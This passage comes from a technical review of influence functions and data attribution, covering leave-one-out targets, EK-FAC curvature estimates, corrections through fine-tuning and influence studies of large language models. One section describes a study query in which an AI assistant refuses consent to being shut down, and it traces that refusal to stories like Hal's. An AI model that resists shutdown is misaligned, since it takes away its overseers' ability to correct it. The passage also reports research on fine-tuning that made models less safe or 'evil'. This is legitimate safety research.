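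They tested this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, computing the predicted leave-one-out results from the exact derivative along the training path. Across individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero. When they averaged both over hundreds of random seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The runs with and without an example did not share seeds, so the high correlation did not depend on keeping the two runs aligned. Wei and colleagues had found almost no correlation on the same dataset, but their scores came from a single finished model.

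Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the response along the training path converges to the classical influence function. The main conditions are:

- The model trains with SGD, and the learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.
- Training converges to a local minimum, and does so fast enough.
- The gradient of the re-weighted example has no component along directions in which the minimum is flat.

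The response can still keep a component along the flat directions, which the influence function misses, but this made little difference to the predictions in Schioppa and colleagues' tests. If training ends at a saddle point instead, they expect the response to grow without limit. In the concrete model, predictions from the classical formula and from the exact derivative had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This agreement between two ways of computing the derivative does not show that either predicts the effect of a real deletion, because that also depends on the linear expansion.

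The theorem is compatible with the fading of influence because the conditions are different. Near a minimum, positive curvature pulls two runs back together, as it did in the one-parameter model with h = 2, and a shrinking learning rate lets them settle. In the fading experiment, BERT was still training at a constant learning rate, and the ResNet's Hessian had a strongly negative eigenvalue. The theorem also concerns the influence function evaluated where training ends, whereas Schioppa and colleagues evaluated it where further training began.

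Averaging over batch orders probably explains why the scores can predict an example's average effect even when they fail in every single run. Fixing the order of the batches makes two runs comparable, but the way training amplifies a small difference between them still depends on that order. After enough steps, the amplified difference can outweigh the example's typical effect. Other orders amplify the difference differently, so over many orders these variations largely cancel and leave the average effect.

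The average across training runs is the right target for someone deciding what data to train the next model on. Explaining the behaviour of one existing model is a different task, which Lee and colleagues call single-model attribution. Its results can differ widely even between nearly identical runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of two images in the training order of a small MNIST network. One image's score was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

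The average effect can also leave out useful information. Panda and colleagues give the example of two suspect data points. Deleting one always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who can train many models and keep the best should delete the second point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found cases in MNIST where removing examples changed the spread of the results much more than the mean, and they recommend comparing whole distributions.

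Training hundreds of models is practical only for small networks. *LoRIF* (2026) applied the idea to a small language model, training it with each of 50 seeds once on all the data and 50 times with one example left out. Sindlinger and colleagues still list sensitivity to training randomness among the reasons to question leave-one-out as a target.

### Correcting wrong predictions

Fixing a mistake in an existing model may take only a few steps of further training, during which the scores are most reliable. Koh and Liang had suggested finding the training examples behind a mistake, correcting them and retraining. Schioppa and colleagues replaced the retraining with at most 50 steps of fine-tuning, and tried two ways of choosing the examples:

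- **Proponents:** take the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, change their labels to the correct label of the test example, and fine-tune with extra weight on them.
- **Opponents:** take the 50 examples that most oppose the wrong prediction, and fine-tune with extra weight on them as they are.

As a baseline, Schioppa and colleagues relabelled 50 random training examples that carried the label the model had wrongly predicted. They counted how many mistakes each method corrected within 50 steps and how many predictions on 50 other test examples stayed the same.

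On SST-2, both methods corrected far more mistakes than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, relabelling proponents raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps, and opponents did not help. With two classes, an example that opposes the wrong label usually has the right one, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and only 54% of the opponents had the label the test image needed. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the small gain from proponents reflects the weaker predictions for the ResNet in the fading experiment.

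These results show that influence scores can find examples that change a prediction quickly, but not that those examples caused the mistake. Most labels in both datasets are correct, so relabelling the proponents usually replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it ignored the content of the test example. Relabelling the training sentences most similar to the test example might have worked just as well, without influence scores.

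A smaller experiment came closer to real debugging. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, Schioppa and colleagues looked for misclassified test comments that had a mislabelled training comment as a strong proponent. For example, one training comment apologised for a "stupid edit" and was labelled toxic. It supported the same error on a test comment whose writer apologised for asking a silly question. They collected 14 such pairs. As a control, they shuffled the proponents among the test comments with the same type of error.

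| | Matching proponent | Shuffled proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence score | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Mean steps to correct the prediction | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Median steps | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Other predictions unchanged | 98.1% | 96.3% |

The control is strict because even a shuffled proponent was a mislabelled comment of the right kind, often with a fairly high score. But 14 hand-picked pairs are too few to estimate how often the method would find a real labelling error, or how often a developer would have to reject a proponent with a correct label.

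Wei and colleagues tested the search for wrong labels more systematically, though they measured the effects of further training instead of computing influence scores. They flipped 20% of the labels in a sample of training examples and checked whether these effects separated the flipped examples from the others. A flipped example ranked above an unflipped one 99.5% of the time on SST-2, 75.8% on a credit dataset and 62.7% on an income dataset; guessing would give 50% on each. Even measuring sensitivity directly can therefore be an unreliable way to find wrong labels.

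A successful correction can also have side effects. Schioppa and colleagues counted how many other predictions changed, but did not check whether similar test examples also improved or whether unrelated ones got worse. They warn that fine-tuning on a few influential examples could teach the model accidental features of those examples, and they recommend that developers weigh each correction against the model's overall performance.

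## What this means for influence studies of large language models

Researchers can test whether influence scores picked useful examples for a small classifier by training it further. In large language models, they have used the scores mostly to explain where a behaviour comes from, which is harder to check. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores for four research models at the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

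Grosse and colleagues (2023) asked which texts in a model's pretraining data made a given answer more likely. Pretraining data is the large collection of text from which a model first learns to predict text. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion. In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent, and the assistant refuses. The influence score of a training sequence estimates how much the log-probability of the completion would rise if the data contained one more copy of that sequence.

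### Estimating the curvature and searching the data

One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, can have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. That makes about 2.4 million weights, and a curvature matrix with 5.6 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues avoided such matrices with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature):

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own curvature matrix.
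2. Replace each matrix with two much smaller ones. The gradient for a weight is the product of the signal that enters through it and the gradient at the output it feeds. If these two vary independently, one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients are enough. For the layer above, the two have about 10 million entries together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices and combine them into directions for the whole layer.
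4. Measure the curvature along each direction afresh, as the average squared gradient in that direction. This corrects part of the error from assuming independence.
5. Add a damping constant, a tenth of the layer's average curvature, and divide the query's gradient along each direction by the total.

The first four steps happen only once per model, whereas LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang preferred, can need thousands of iterations for every query. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. These layers contain most of the parameters, but the scores miss any influence that acts through the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

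The other step that required a lot of computation was calculating the gradients of the training sequences. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, and a naive search repeats it for every query. One shortcut was to calculate gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive tokens with the query. But this excludes texts that express a similar idea in different words, which interested Grosse and colleagues most. For an unfiltered search, they compressed the query gradients so that many fit in memory together, then compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which was still only a fraction of the corpus.

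### The target of the scores

Grosse and colleagues did not expect the scores to match retraining. Their target was the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) of Bae and colleagues, which gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n)·Σ_i D_i(θ, θ_s) + ε·l_x(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ_s‖²

Here θ_s are the current parameters, whether or not training has converged. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to the current ones. The Bregman divergence D_i is the loss at the new outputs, minus the loss at the current outputs, minus the linear approximation, taken at the current outputs, of the change in loss. For the squared error ½(y − t)², the label t cancels and D_i is ½(y − y_s)², where y_s is the current output. The second term re-weights the example x, as in the perturbed loss. The third penalises distance from the current parameters.

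With ε = 0, the current parameters are already the best solution, so continuing to optimise changes nothing. In ordinary retraining, by contrast, a model that had not converged would keep improving on all its data, and this could hide the effect of x. Differentiating the solution at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇l_x(θ_s)

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of JᵀH_yJ over the training data. J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The full Hessian also includes a term for the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, which can make its eigenvalues negative. That term drops out here because the divergence has zero slope at the current outputs. The eigenvalues of G are all zero or positive, and adding λ makes them all positive.

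Bae and colleagues divided the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, between retraining from new random parameters and retraining from the current ones
- the proximity gap, which comes from penalising distance
- the non-convergence gap, which comes from removing the effect of extra training
- the linearization error, from using a derivative in place of the actual solution
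- the solver error, from approximating the inverse matrix

The first three separate retraining from the PBRF, and only the last two separate the PBRF from the scores. In most of the neural networks they tested, the two errors were at least ten times smaller than the gaps. For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. These are the rank correlations between the influence scores and the changes in test loss on MNIST:

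| Network | Retraining, random start | Retraining, warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, the individual figures are uncertain, but the PBRF is the best match in all five rows. LeNet's ordinary correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, much higher than its rank correlation, so a few large effects probably account for most of the agreement.

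Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the same target, the PBRF, first on small networks trained on tabular and image data, then on the 810-million-parameter language model. The small-network tests used 500 random training examples and ten test examples, and the language-model test used five queries. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than the plain gradient product. Grosse and colleagues did not repeat the test on the three larger models, and they state that they did not examine how well the PBRF reflects real training.

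### A penalty or a limited number of steps

The PBRF uses a penalty to keep the new model close to the current one, whereas Schioppa and colleagues limit the number of further training steps. As Bae and colleagues had noted, the two are closely related, because stopping early has a similar effect to penalising distance when the loss is quadratic.

A single direction with constant curvature h and a unit gradient on x shows how similar they are. Per unit of ε, the penalty lets the parameter move by 1/(h + λ), while T steps at learning rate η move it by (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h. When the curvature is zero, these distances become 1/λ and ηT, so they match if λ = 1/(ηT). With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps correspond to λ = 0.1:

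| Curvature | Distance after 100 steps | Distance with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| −0.5 | 261 | at most 10 |

The PBRF and further training agree well except where the curvature is negative. There, training amplifies the change at every step, but the Gauss-Newton matrix contains no negative curvature, so the penalty limits the distance to 1/λ. Influence scores can therefore match the PBRF closely and still fail to predict further training. The PBRF also holds the model's outputs near their current values, while in real training the outputs, gradients and curvature all keep changing. Matching the PBRF shows that a method solves its own equations accurately, but experiments like those on the fading of influence are needed to find how many training steps the scores remain useful for.

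Schioppa and colleagues objected that earlier analyses, including that of Bae and colleagues, relied on some form of strict convexity. This objection applies to the classical derivation but not to the PBRF. Bae and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss when they introduce the classical formula, but the PBRF only needs a loss that is convex in the model's outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models) meet this condition even when the network is non-convex in its parameters. The divergence is then never negative, and the penalty is positive everywhere except at θ_s, so θ_s is the unique solution at ε = 0. For small ε, the implicit function theorem guarantees a unique solution nearby. Theorem 1 of Schioppa and colleagues uses the same theorem, and neither result covers large ε.

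Grosse and colleagues do not address this dispute. Their review of related work covers an earlier method by Schioppa's group for speeding up the Hessian calculation, but not the 2023 analysis. They reach a similar view through a different argument, warning that influence functions probably miss large reorganisations of a model during training.

### Which findings need retraining

The Anthropic study's best-supported findings are about what the trained models are sensitive to. For the shutdown query, the 20 highest-scoring sequences in the 810-million-parameter model shared short strings of tokens with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues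 saw the same shift towards shared themes in queries about programming, mathematics and other languages.

Read as a comparison of local sensitivity, this finding doesn't depend on retraining. It does depend on how the researchers chose the examples, because they set aside sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether those scores were errors or real effects. The finding also doesn't show whether the larger model learned its answer from stories like Hal's. Testing that would require training without those stories.

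The finding about word order also describes local sensitivity. A training sequence had a substantial score only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the score almost to zero. This suggests that a model trained on "A is B" will not learn that "B is A", and later training experiments found this failure.

The conclusion that typical answers draw on many training sequences is less secure. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Single sequences had small effects. For a query about trading helpfulness against harmlessness, the top sequence in the largest model scored 0.126, which means one more copy would make the answer about 13% more likely. But adding a copy can have a very different effect from the copies already in the data.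 Once a model predicts a passage almost perfectly, the gradient on that passage is close to zero, and so is its influence score, even if the model learned the behaviour from it. Measuring the passage's original contribution would require training a model without it.

Grosse and colleagues also concluded that role-playing behaviour comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning, because the most influential sequences contained examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. Removing those texts and retraining would test whether the behaviour depends on them, but would not show how the model produces its answers. Many of the answers in the queries came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained, so the scores can suggest how such an answer became possible but not why the assistant gave it.

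Influence scores are therefore most useful for forming hypotheses about which changes to the data would change a model's behaviour. In the word-order result, for example, the scores suggested a general limitation, and separate training experiments confirmed it. A list of plausible-looking sequences is much weaker evidence, because readers can connect a query to many texts that had no effect on the answer.

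### Tests on language models in 2026

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain the property that a model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that had a particular property. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

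The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts about the world. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. The best results were 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, the best results were 35% and 26% on two corpora. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the fourth step above, was the most consistent method overall, and the gradient product was the weakest.

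These figures are based on the difference between a sentence's scores for a correct test sentence and for an incorrect variant. People who investigate a real model often have no such pair, and the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough for two of the four patterns.

The remaining sentences were often relevant too. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% of the top-ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact and 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped the model learn, since the filter had also removed sentences with a single name if the name was uncommon. So the experiment can't always distinguish indirect evidence from scoring errors.

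*LoRIF* tested the size of the effects more directly in the leave-one-out experiment with 50 seeds, which trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 blocks of text in 2,550 runs. For 50 randomly chosen blocks, the rank correlation between the average scores and the average changes in loss was 0.397 across 487 test texts, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses the gradients. The correlation is clearly better than chance but far too low to rank single examples reliably. Each run lasted only 384 steps, so the result is only weak evidence about training as long as that used for large models.

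The same paper tested EK-FAC, the curvature estimate in the Anthropic study, by training GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of a larger corpus. The EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.394 with the actual losses, compared with 0.058 for the gradient product. EK-FAC therefore improves predictions of retraining considerably, at least in a small model.

Rankings can be useful for choosing groups of examples even if they are unreliable for single ones. For each of ten test texts, *LoRIF* removed the top-ranked 1% of that corpus and retrained. This raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it, by 2.87 on average, while removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.68. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the difference came from which examples were missing.

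Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to change model behaviour during fine-tuning. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by how strongly they supported or opposed abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters in each condition.

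An influence score is a prediction about deletion and up-weighting, but both had weak effects throughout training and sometimes shifted behaviour in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses had large effects in the intended direction, and these were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples. They found a similar contrast when they targeted refusals of harmful requests in the seven-billion-parameter model. These are its scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which the unmodified fine-tuning run scored 0.841 and higher is safer:

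| Change | Examples scored as supporting refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight should have made the model safer but made it less safe, and deleting random examples did more damage than deleting the supposedly important ones. Rewriting the responses worked in both directions, though teaching refusal also made the model reject more harmless requests. This success shows that the scores located examples that matter for the behaviour, but not that the derivative was accurate, because a new response has a different gradient from the one used to compute the score.

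Deletion can work if enough of the data share the unwanted property. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, another language model rated the retrained model as substantially less "evil" for all four datasets.

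Kowal and colleagues deleted many examples that all pushed the model in the same direction, whereas Luo and colleagues changed a small part of an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. Accurate derivatives may not have been necessary either. Kowal and colleagues also ranked examples by how strongly each one activated a direction inside the model associated with the trait. This method needs no gradients and ran about 20 times faster than influence functions, yet it did about as well in many of the tests.
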